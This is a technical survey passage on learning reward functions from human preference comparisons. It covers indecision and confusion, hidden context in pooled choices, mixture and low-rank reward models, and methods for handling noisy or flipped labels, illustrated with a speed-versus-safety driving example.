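An example shows how the algorithm would misinterpret carelessness. Suppose one trajectory is four points better than another on both speed and safety, and the parameters are α = 0.5, β = −0.5 and γ = 0.5. A chooser who follows the model says "better" 96% of the time and "incomparable" 1% of the time. If her attention lapses on a fifth of all questions and she presses "incomparable" each time it does, her answers to this question become 77% "better" and 21% "incomparable".

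The proportions among the other three answers have not changed, so the two components of the learned difference still add up to 8. Only a larger spread between them can explain the extra "incomparable" answers. With β unchanged, the difference that fits her answers perfectly is (8.5, −0.5) instead of (4, 4), so the algorithm mistakes an option that is better in every way for a trade-off.

Drago and colleagues include β partly to allow for slight irrationality, and it helps. If the data also contain pairs of identical clips, her frequent "incomparable" answers to those pairs raise the estimate of β to about 0.5, and the learned difference becomes (7.1, 0.9). But β adds a constant to a score, while her lapses affect a constant share of her answers. When one option is far better, its score is so much larger than β that her lapses look like conflict again. For a true difference of (8, 8), the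 learned difference is (16.6, −0.6) even with the higher β.

This kind of carelessness is detectable because, under the model, doubling every difference between two trajectories must double the gap between the objectives. Here the gap grows from 6.2 to 17.3, so no single reward vector fits both pairs.

Confusion that depends on what the clips show is harder to detect. Suppose the passenger cannot judge clips filmed in heavy rain, and calls a pair incomparable whenever only one clip is rainy. The algorithm can fit these answers by giving rain a high value on one objective and a low value on the other. The sum of the two objectives is unaffected, so a car that weights them equally behaves properly. But a car driven by only one objective would either seek out rain or avoid it.

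Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue for letting people report indecision anyway. They distinguish conflict, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley spares one's mother or 1,000 people, from indifference, as when choosing whether to spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In their simulations, forcing undecided people to choose made learning less accurate, severely on some measures and modestly on others. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when a single answer option covered both conflict and indifference. Their model included no other sources of indecision, so the results do not cover people who are undecided because they are confused.

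Flanigan and Si also point out that some priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions. A passenger who wants the car to give way to cyclists and drivers equally often cannot tell from one pair of clips which is better. She might call them incomparable because she can't see how often the car gives way to each group overall.

A fifth answer, "I can't tell", would let choosers report confusion instead of answering "incomparable". Researchers could also take a sample of the "incomparable" answers and ask those choosers which option is faster and which is safer. If a chooser names the same option both times, those two objectives do not conflict. This brings back the per-objective questions that Drago and colleagues wanted to avoid, but only for a small part of the data. Researchers could also show the same clips again more slowly, which should reduce confusion but not remove a real conflict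 between objectives.

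## Recovering hidden objectives from pooled choices

The chooser studied by Drago and colleagues can report a conflict, but many preference datasets record only which option won and which lost. Without a record of who chose or by what criterion, disagreement between people looks like noise.

Suppose half of all passengers care only about speed and half only about safety, and everyone answers with a precision of 1. They compare two trajectories, one of which is two points faster and two points less safe, a difference of (2, −2). The speed passengers choose the faster one 88% of the time, and the safety passengers choose it 12% of the time. The pooled share is 50%, the same as if nobody had a preference.

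### What an even split can mean

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) points out that three very different populations can produce this split. Everyone may be answering at random, two camps may hold firm and opposite views, or people may want to answer "neither" but not have that option. Anonymous yes-or-no answers determine only the average preference, however many are collected.

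Asking the same person twice helps distinguish lasting disagreement between people from noise in their answers. In the example, two different passengers disagree 50% of the time, but a passenger who answers twice contradicts herself only 21% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two figures measures lasting disagreement whatever form the noise takes, provided that a person's two answers are independent given her preference. This assumption may fail if people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Adding a "neither" button shows how many people had no preference.

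With the settings of the paper's simulations, the formal guarantee for a single question requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single answers. The simulations needed only 512 single answers and at most 64 of every other kind per question.

### Fitting a mixture of reward functions

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) fits several reward functions at once. Each is a weighted sum of known features and accounts for an unknown share of the answers. The reward function that produced each answer also remains unknown.

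People rank several trajectories instead of comparing two. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the reward. With M reward functions and shares α₁ to α_M, the mixture is

P(ranking) = α₁P₁(ranking) + … + α_M P_M(ranking)

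A speed passenger ranking the trajectories A (4, 1), B (1, 3) and D (2, 2) picks A first 84% of the time and then D over B 73% of the time. She therefore gives the order A, D, B 62% of the time. A safety passenger gives that order 2% of the time. In the half-and-half population, it makes up 32% of the answers, compared with 17% if everyone were indifferent.

### Why pairs fail and rankings work

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof that one pairwise choice per person cannot identify a mixture. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite, choices on every pair split evenly, whatever the weights are. The table shows the same problem with choosers who make no errors.

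| Population | Share choosing either option in any pair | Favourite among A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, D, B and half rank B, D, A | 50% | A or B, half each |
| Half rank A, B, D and half rank D, B, A | 50% | A or D, half each |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | A third each |

Rankings work because they link several comparisons by the same person. In the first population, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers D to B, but separate answers from different people cannot show this. In theory, it is enough for each person to pick a favourite from three options. Chidambaram and colleagues use a result from econometrics to show that such answers identify the whole distribution of weights, if utility is a weighted sum of known features and the options vary enough.

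Recording which answers came from the same person provides a similar link, which the paper's training method uses. The method estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, trains one language model per type on answers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

The proof relies on two groups with exactly opposite preferences. Known objectives with non-negative weights rule this out, since nobody prefers a slower car for its own sake, and pooled pairs then contain some evidence that people weight the objectives differently. In the half-and-half population with a precision of 1, an option that is four points faster and equally safe wins 74% of the time, while one that is two points better on both objectives wins 88% of the time. A single reward with equal weights would predict the same rate for both. But this evidence depends on everyone's noise following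 the Bradley-Terry formula.

Myers and colleagues rely on a theorem guaranteeing that two reward functions can be identified from rankings of six options, and six from rankings of eight. The condition is sufficient, and in one of their simulations the method learned five reward functions from rankings of six options, more than the two the theorem guarantees.

### Landing a spacecraft and shelving a banana

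In the main simulations, pairs of scripted experts with random weights ranked six trajectories at a time. Over 15 rankings, the typical error of a single reward function hardly changed, while that of the two-part mixture fell steadily. Choosing questions by expected information rather than at random reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% on a spacecraft-landing task and 25% on a robot task.

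The number of reward functions must be set in advance, but setting it too high does little harm. When the true number was five, a model with seven reward functions predicted rankings as well as a model with five, and only the model with a single reward function did much worse.

The first user study had 24 participants. Each question came with an instruction to prefer either a soft landing or staying in the air, and the algorithm had no access to that instruction. In the second, 26 people worked in pairs and ranked videos of a robot placing a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf was for cooked meals, the middle one was full of fruit, and the bottom one held toys. The table shows the average log-likelihood of new rankings, where higher is better. The first row can be calculated directly, because six options have 720 possible orders.

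| Method | Spacecraft | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Treating all orders as equally likely | −6.58 | −6.58 |
| Single-reward baseline | −8.23 | −5.21 |
| Mixture of two rewards | −5.91 | −4.70 |

The mixture gave the spacecraft rankings about twice the probability that random guessing would, and the robot rankings over six times. The baseline added up the features of each top-ranked trajectory and scaled the resulting weights to unit length. It did worse than guessing on the spacecraft, so beating it is not very impressive. On the robot, the mixture's advantage over the baseline was not statistically significant. The study measured only predictions, so it is unclear whether the two learned rewards corresponded to landing and hovering. As in *LEMUR*, each learned reward is a complete utility function, so it matches a single objective only if some people care about nothing else.

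MixDPO, a recent method for language models, learns how sensitivity to preferences is distributed across a population, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). This seems closer to letting choice precision vary than to finding new objectives.

### Counting votes instead of averaging utility

Fitting one reward to pooled choices is much more common than fitting a mixture. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what this single reward represents. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the algorithm's input, such as the chooser's identity, criterion or lapses of attention.

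If all pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled choices provably ranks the options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

Suppose 60% of passengers care only about speed, 40% care only about safety, and nobody makes mistakes. The data contain A, B and a third trajectory, E, in which the car drives slowly but follows the lorry too closely.

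| Trajectory | Speed and safety | Average utility | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, overtake | (4, 1) | 2.8 | 60% against B, 60% against E | 60% |
| B, stay behind | (1, 3) | 1.8 | 40% against A, 100% against E | 70% |
| E, crawl | (0.5, 2) | 1.1 | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The learned reward ranks B first, although A has the highest average utility and a majority prefers A to each alternative. If E were not in the data, A would come first. The learned order of two trajectories can therefore depend on which other trajectories are in the data.

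Borda count also rewards lying. If the speed passengers falsely claim to prefer E to B, B's count falls to 40% and A wins.

The learned ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent across options. This assumption is reasonable for random error, but not when people disagree much more about some options than others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the Borda result to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on choices without fitting a separate reward.

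As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In one version, every option has a mean and a variance, and the chance that one option is chosen over another depends on the difference between their means relative to their combined spread. They tested this on a dataset of chatbot answers in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained the model on the helpfulness choices alone, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variance in utility. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness choices alone and 53% for both sets together.

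The drop shows that the method can detect mixed criteria, but not what those criteria are, and random mistakes would also widen the distributions. The method also treats every option separately. For example, if each half of a trip is worth 2 to one group of passengers and 0 to the other, everyone gets 2 when the halves please different groups, but when both halves please the same group, that group gets 4 and the other gets 0. The distributions for the separate halves are identical in both cases.

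### Pareto-optimal learning

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats each group's reward function as a single unit, without splitting it into components. Its method treats every recorded choice as a separate objective, which a candidate reward function either satisfies or does not. The paper proves that, without noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to these choices.

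The algorithm finds such candidates using lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing. It puts the recorded choices in random order and goes through them one at a time, discarding every candidate that gets the current choice wrong. If all the remaining candidates get it wrong, they all stay. The process ends when one candidate is left or the choices run out.

Suppose the candidate speed weights are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.9. The speed passengers chose A over B and D over B, and the safety passengers chose B over A and D over A.

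| Choice that comes first | Candidates that satisfy it | Candidate that wins in the end |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.45 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D over B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B over A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D over A | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The selection never picks the compromise weight of 0.45, which neither group holds. The algorithm repeats the selection with new random orders until it has filled a population, makes small random changes to the selected weights, and starts again. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes earlier work proving that this kind of selection picks only candidates on the boundaries of the Pareto front.

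The method is vulnerable to noise because an accidental choice counts as much as one that reflects a minority view. If each choice removes half the candidates, ten choices reduce 1,000 candidates to about one. With 15% of labels flipped, all ten are correct only 20% of the time. A wrong label does no harm if no remaining candidate fits it. However, the main experiments don't vary the noise, so they don't show how often this helps.

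In those experiments, the method found a suitable policy for each of two groups who preferred different doors in a small grid world, while repeated runs of a standard method served only one group. On simulated robot tasks, where one group wanted slow, safe movement and the other wanted speed, the method found good policies for each group and better compromises than the baselines did. Someone still has to pick the right member of the population for each user. In a simple synthetic test, this took a set of labelled choices from each group that was 2% the size of the training data.

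The language-model experiment used the same helpfulness and harmlessness choices as before. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward function scores a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The cautious versions score each answer using a low value from its range of possible utilities.

| Method | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
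| One reward, harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One reward, all choices | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of utilities, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of utilities, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Pareto-optimal set, average | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Pareto-optimal set, cautious | 15.0% | 65.7% |

The Pareto-optimal set does best if one averages the rewards, but the cautious distribution does slightly better on both measures. Judging by the 3.7% in the second row, recording each annotator's criterion would be more useful than either method, since a developer could then use the harmlessness reward as a separate check. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) suggests that such records could also show how much people care about each objective, based on how often they report it.

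### Principal components of language-model choices

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to extract many reward dimensions from ordinary choices between two answers. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers φ, called an embedding, which has 2,048 entries in a small model. A standard reward model computes a weighted sum of these entries. Luo and colleagues instead take the difference z between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers for 550,000 pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. They compute the principal components of z, which are the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, and use each one as a separate reward.

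To adapt to a new user, the method measures how well each component predicts a few of her choices. It then weights each component in proportion to exp(−loss), so more accurate components count for more.

The "users" in the tests were categories of questions, such as humour or scientific rigour. The researchers gave the method five choices per category for RPR, the first test set in the table, and 15 for RewardBench, the second. The method used the 100 components with the most variance. As a control, the researchers replaced these components with 100 random directions and used the same choices. They drew the random directions in two ways, and the table shows the better result.

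| Test set and base model | One trained reward | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma 2B | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR, Llama 3 8B | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench, Llama 3 8B | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The random directions are a fairer comparison than the single reward, which could not adapt to the categories. With Gemma 2B, the random directions account for about 70% of the improvement, so most of it came from adapting to a few choices rather than from finding special directions. The principal components still did better than the random directions in every row, and by much more when the embeddings came from a general chatbot instead of a reward model. With the chatbot embeddings, random directions reached only 63% on RPR, against 75% for the single reward and 80% for the components.

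### Where the labels go

The principal components depend on the average of zzᵀ, the matrix of products of every pair of entries in z. Flipping a label changes z to −z, which leaves every product unchanged, so random labels would produce the same components. If the software first subtracts the average of z, the labels affect the components only through that average.

This makes the components immune to label noise, but only because they hardly use the labels. They describe how the answers in the dataset differ from each other. If most pairs of driving clips differed mainly in the colour of the car, colour would be the first component even if nobody cared about it. Information about what people want comes from the earlier training of the base reward model and the few choices used for adaptation.

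Luo and colleagues justify the method by arguing that the best preference direction approximately satisfies the equation for a principal component, but they miss a minus sign. They approximate 1 − σ(x), where σ is the logistic function, by ½ + cx without giving the value of c, which is −¼. With this value, the equation's only solution is a reward of zero. We should expect this under the paper's assumption that the differences average to zero, because chosen answers then have no consistent advantage for a weighted sum to detect.

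### Do the dimensions mean anything to a person?

Some components clearly capture real preferences. With Gemma 2B, one component predicted 96% of the humour choices, compared with 69% for the single trained reward. The component for each category was chosen as the best of 100, but luck cannot explain such a high score. With about 80 test pairs, the best of 100 random guessers would get about 64% right.

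Calling this component "humour" would still be wrong, because it was also the joint best predictor of user-friendliness, and with Llama 3, other components predicted humour best. The labels come from test categories that others had already defined, so the method can match its components to known criteria but cannot name new ones. Luo and colleagues say they did not examine each component by hand and do not control what it means. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, nevertheless calls the method highly interpretable.

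Requiring the components to be perpendicular gives a unique answer, but it does not make them meaningful. Human criteria often overlap. For example, the combinations of components that best predicted storytelling and humour had a correlation of about 0.87.

Low-rank reward models combine shared basis rewards with weights for each user, as Eldagla and colleagues do. They use the labels more directly but require choices to be grouped by user. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. For a new user, it keeps the basis rewards fixed and learns only the user's weights from a few choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a similar model, initialised by factorising a table of users and their choices.

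The limits on the weights reduce the matrix ambiguity but don't remove it. Suppose the users' speed weights range from 0.3 to 0.5. Pure speed and pure safety would work as basis rewards, but the overall utilities of the two most extreme users would predict the same choices, since every other user's utility is a mixture of those two. The data would rule out the second pair only if some users cared only about speed and others only about safety.

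Researchers could test a component's meaning directly by showing people pairs of answers that differ only on that component and asking them to describe the difference. The component's name would be justified if most people gave the same description and the same component appeared again in data from other prompts.

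## Simulated choosers that make mistakes

Most of the methods so far were tested with scripted choosers that never err or that err exactly as the method assumes. Other experiments add known errors to a scripted chooser's answers and measure how much worse the trained agent performs. Nearly all of these experiments use a single-number reward, so they don't show whether errors distort the balance between objectives. Some arithmetic can give part of the answer.

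### The B-Pref errors

The practice largely goes back to the 2021 B-Pref benchmark, for which Lee and colleagues programmed simulated choosers to depart from perfect choice in five ways. In the table, G is a segment's return, rₜ is the true reward at step t, and H is the number of steps in the segment.

| Departure | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(A) − G(B)])) | β = 1 |
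| Flip | Reverse the answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Short-sightedness | Replace G with Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipped question | No answer if both returns are below a threshold | A tenth of the agent's current average return per segment |
| Tie | y = ½ if the returns differ by less than a threshold | The same threshold |

Lee and colleagues started with a perfect chooser and changed one behavior at a time. Two standard algorithms coped with skips and ties but often did poorly with flips and random choices. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later reported results for one of these algorithms, PEBBLE. The Walker and Quadruped tasks use simulated walking robots and have a maximum return of 1,000. The other two tasks use a robot arm.

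| Chooser | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Declares ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips questions | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Flips 10% | 749 | Not reported | 93% | Not reported |
| Flips 30% | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Flips did by far the most damage, even though the 30% runs used at least twice as many answers as the 10% runs. Ties and skips did no harm. For a reward vector, ties should be especially useful, because a passenger who finds overtaking (A) and staying behind (B) equally good must have a speed weight close to 0.4.

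Random choice usually does less damage than flipping. Its errors fall mainly on close comparisons, whereas flips, as *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out, produce labels that no reward function can explain. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compared the two error patterns on a spacecraft-landing task, with about 25% of labels wrong in each case. The agent's return was 262 with correct labels, 258 with errors on near-ties, and 70 with independent flips. A version that also trained a critic (a network that predicts future results) scored 259 with independent flips, so the damage also depends on the learning algorithm.

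Recent papers still use the benchmark's five simulated errors. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five at once to simulated users with different preferences, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to yes-or-no ratings of single clips.

### What flips do to a vector

If a chooser would pick an option with probability P and a share ε of her answers flip, the recorded share is

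ε + (1 − 2ε)P

An algorithm that doesn't account for the flips converts this share back into a difference in utility. The table uses a flip rate of 15% and a precision of 1.

| True difference in utility | Chance of the better option | Recorded share | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 59% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 85% | 1.73 |

Suppose a passenger has weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety. One question offers her 2.5 extra points of speed, worth 2 to her, and another offers 2.5 extra points of safety, worth 0.5. The true ratio is 4 to 1, but the ratio inferred from her answers is about 3.4 to 1, which gives weights of (0.77, 0.23). Although the flips in her answers are random, they bias the estimate, and asking the same questions again does not reduce that bias.

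How much flipped answers distort the learned weights depends on the questions. If the differences between options are very small, flips with probability ε shrink them all by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, so their ratios stay the same. The proportions between the weights also stay the same if the differences follow a normal distribution and the algorithm fits one set of weights without fixing the precision. In both cases, the main effect is that the algorithm needs more questions. Near a tie, flips multiply the number needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2 at 15% flips, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

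If the flip rate is known, an algorithm can undo the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss used for language models:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded answer) − ε × loss(opposite answer)] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the loss on the intended answers. Its denominator is zero at ε = 0.5, because the labels contain no information at that point. The correction works on the predicted probability of each answer, so it also applies when that probability comes from a reward vector.

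Knowing the objectives also makes it possible to estimate ε, using the same kind of question that separates precision from weights. If one option is far better on both speed and safety, a passenger who picks the other 15% of the time is making mistakes, however she weighs the two. No comparable check exists when the reward is a single number that the algorithm has yet to learn.

### Uneven attention

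Flips affect all objectives alike, but people may overlook one objective more often than another. Suppose a passenger has equal weights but fails to notice safety in 40% of questions, perhaps because speed is easier to see in a short clip. For small differences the logistic curve is nearly straight, so her answers reflect the average of the weights she actually applies:

0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 0.3)

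These are about (0.63, 0.37) when rescaled to sum to one. If she put all her weight on speed whenever she overlooked safety, the result would be (0.7, 0.3).

The same lapses can change how the car drives. A passenger with true weights of (0.3, 0.7) prefers to stay behind the lorry. If she overlooks safety in 40% of questions, her apparent weights are about (0.42, 0.58). With a precision of 1, the lapses raise how often she picks overtaking from 38% to 51%. A car using the inferred weights overtakes.

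More data does not remove this tilt. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry randomness changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the learned reward still improved with more comparisons, following the same curve as before with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that extra samples are needed to average out the noise. An inattentive passenger's lapses, however, all shift the estimate in the same direction, so a hundred times as many answers would make the estimate of (0.42, 0.58) ten times more precise without bringing it closer to (0.3, 0.7).

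Well-chosen questions can expose the problem if the objectives are known. When two clips are equally fast but one is far safer, this passenger picks the safer one only 80% of the time, whereas she almost always picks a far faster clip over an equally safe one. Ordinary flips would lower both rates equally. Asking only which clip is safer might help more, since it directs her attention to safety.

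Short-sightedness can similarly skew weights when objectives earn reward at different times. Suppose one clip earns an extra point of speed spread evenly over 50 steps, and another earns an extra point of safety at the last step. With B-Pref's setting of γ = 0.9, the safety point counts five times as much, so equal weights on speed and safety look like (0.17, 0.83). If safety-relevant events were equally likely at every step, the effect would cancel on average.

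### RIME and the filtering of suspect answers

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, is designed to detect wrong labels without knowing who made them or how common they are. It relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so it treats a label as suspect if the partly trained reward model gives it a very low probability.

For each answer, the algorithm computes the loss, −ln of the probability that the model gave to that answer. It keeps the answer if the loss is below

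−ln ρ + 0.5ρ + k × s

Here ρ is the largest loss among trusted answers at the last update, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The multiplier k falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter. If ρ is 0.3 and s is 0.5, the algorithm at first keeps any answer the model gave at least a 6% chance, and later requires 16%. It discards most of the rest, but if the model gave an answer less than a 0.1% chance, the algorithm reverses the label and trains on that.

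The filter needs a reasonable reward model to start from, so Cheng and colleagues train the model to predict the exploration bonus during initial exploration. They call this a warm start. They tested error rates from 10% to 30%. The table shows results at 30%, with five runs per task. The middle row shows a simpler method that discards the answers with the highest losses, up to 30% of the data, a limit that matches the true error rate.

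| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no filter | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Discard the highest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Without the warm start, RIME scored only 457 on Walker, hardly better than PEBBLE. Even with filtering, RIME also needed more answers when more of them were wrong. With 10,000 answers on Button Press, its success rate fell from 99.9% with 10% of the answers flipped to 39% with 30% flipped. Doubling the number of answers raised the 39% to 80%.

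Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics, who gave 100 answers to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written. RIME learned consecutive backflips and did much better than PEBBLE.

However, a label that contradicts the programmed reward is not always a mistake. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels in two datasets of robot-hand movements contradicted the programmed reward 55% and 60% of the time. Carelessness alone should produce contradictions at most 50% of the time, so the people may well have been judging by other criteria.

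### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a chooser

When the data record who gave each answer, an algorithm can judge the choosers instead of the individual answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* learns one reward for everyone and one trust value αₖ for each chooser k:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ[R(A) − R(B)]))

Here R is the learned reward summed along a trajectory, and αₖ is a choice precision. It is positive for a reliable chooser, near zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who consistently prefers the worse option. The negative value makes that last chooser's answers useful evidence.

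Reversing the sign of R and of every αₖ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data do not determine the reward's sign. To choose a sign, the method starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in every chooser, so the majority determines the direction of the first updates. The table shows how often the learned reward had the correct sign in 200 runs with four simulated choosers.

| Choosers | Large random starting reward | Starting reward of zero |
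|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

With ten choosers, the method succeeded about 99% of the time whenever reliable choosers outnumbered reversed ones. It also improved policies on four simulated robot tasks where the performance of PEBBLE, which weights all choosers equally, collapsed.

With several objectives, one trust value per person may not be enough, because it cannot describe someone who judges speed carefully but often overlooks safety. A separate trust value for each person and objective could describe such a person, if people answered about one objective at a time.

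### The strongest recent results

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models at once. Each model selects the 60% of answers that best fit its predictions and passes them to another model for training, so that a model doesn't just reinforce its own errors. The method also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. When 40% of the answers were flipped on the Button Press task, a single demonstration raised success from about 40% to about 90%.

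In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine four reward functions, and a network weights them for each trajectory. They started with real labels from 100 crowd workers and flipped some of them. No single reward function has to fit all the conflicting labels, though the method doesn't filter any out.

*RoDiF* (2026) fine-tunes diffusion policies, a type of robot controller, directly on comparisons. For language models, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests the loss correction with a known flip rate. It scores each model by how often its answers beat those of a model trained on correct labels, so a score of 50% would mean the flips did not make its answers worse.

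| Method | Task | Errors | Result | Comparison with the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREND | Three robot-arm tasks | 40% flips | Over 80% success | About half that or complete failure for PEBBLE and RIME with the same demonstrations |
| PrefMoE | Six locomotion tasks | Crowd labels plus 30% flips | About 74, where 100 is expert level | 60 for RIME, 57 for a single reward function |
| RoDiF | Robot control | 30% corrupted labels | 84% success | 78% for the best alternative |
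| Corrected loss | Chatbot answers | 30% flips | 40% win rate | 34.5% without the correction |

The rows are not comparable because the tasks and measures differ. TREND was tested at the highest error rate but had demonstrations, and the corrected loss was given the exact flip rate.

### Errors that depend on the clips

In most of these tests, every answer has the same chance of being flipped. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) makes the errors depend on what the clips show. Of the cases measured, this is the closest to uneven attention. For example, the simulated choosers make more mistakes when two clips look alike or when the robot's joint forces differ a lot.

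RIME's score depended on the type of error. With 30% errors on Walker, it scored 363 under uniform flips and 625 when errors followed the joint forces, perhaps because that pattern was easy to spot. On a running robot, also at 30%, it scored 473 under uniform flips but 182 when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model rated as nearly equal. At 40%, those scores fell to 309 and 2. RIME was the only one of the four algorithms with a filter, but across all the error types and rates, it was not the best in 94% of cases on the running robot, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

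The near-tie errors in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* were harmless because they left the average update unchanged. Li and colleagues instead reversed the label on every pair below a threshold. When errors are consistent in one region, the model learns the wrong order there, and a filter that relies on the model's predictions will then keep the wrong labels.

Errors between similar clips can also do little harm. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the chooser in a pole-balancing task. The model chose wrongly 46% of the time, mostly between similar images, but the agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 when choices were flipped uniformly at random at the same rate. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will perform.

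*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) learns a flip probability for each comparison from its features, which could in principle capture uneven attention. But if the unreliable comparisons are those where safety matters most, the algorithm would have to distinguish people who overlook safety from people who don't care about it, and both groups can make the same choices.

### What applies to reward vectors

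Filters and trust values use only the predicted probability of an answer, so they work on a reward vector without modification, but they may not preserve the balance between objectives. Filtering can distort it in the opposite direction from flips. Suppose the true differences are again 2 and 0.5, no answers are flipped, and a filter discards answers with a predicted probability below 16%. For the larger difference, the less likely answer has a 12% chance, so the filter removes it and all the remaining answers agree. The learned difference then keeps growing until training stops. For the smaller difference, the less likely answer has a 38% chance and stays. The learned ratio therefore rises above the true 4 to 1, even though the chooser followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

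Few experiments have tested how mistaken choices affect the learning of reward vectors. The tests of MORAL with coin tosses, *LEMUR* with up to 15% flips and FPbRL with short-sighted choosers scored the agents' behaviour. They show that agents can still learn useful policies despite some errors, but not how far the errors shifted the weights or components. The shift from 4:1 to 3.4:1 and the tilt from uneven attention are arithmetic predictions that still need to be tested by measuring the learned rewards.

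### Honest answers that look like mistakes

A filter flags answers that differ from the model's predictions. If most passengers weigh speed and safety equally, the model learns their trade-off, and someone who cares mainly about safety looks unreliable. Suppose her weights are 0.1 for speed and 0.9 for safety, everyone has a precision of 1, and the filter uses the RIME thresholds from the example above.

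| First option compared with second | Difference for the majority | Difference for her | What happens to her answer, "second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points faster, 1 point safer | 1.5 | 1.1 | She rarely gives it |
| 10 points faster, 6 points less safe | 2 | −4.4 | Kept early in training, discarded later |
| 20 points faster, 6 points less safe | 7 | −3.4 | Reversed into a vote for speed |

The filter keeps her answers where everyone agrees and removes those where the objectives conflict, but only the removed answers reveal her trade-off. The remaining data make the passengers look more alike than they are. Trust values carry the same risk. If three passengers favour safety, a fourth favours speed, and every question trades safety against speed, the fourth appears to answer backwards. The algorithm would give her negative trust and count her preference for speed as support for safety.

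Even in tests with artificially flipped labels, filters also catch many correct ones. In TREND's hardest setting, 40 of every 100 labels are wrong. The method keeps 60, of which about 80% are correct, so it discards about 12 of the 60 correct labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for language models, estimates the chance that each label is wrong. When 20% of labels were flipped, its estimates averaged 47% for the flipped labels and 20% for the others. Because the others are four times as common, they account for more than 60% of the estimated errors, although some of them may have been wrong to begin with.

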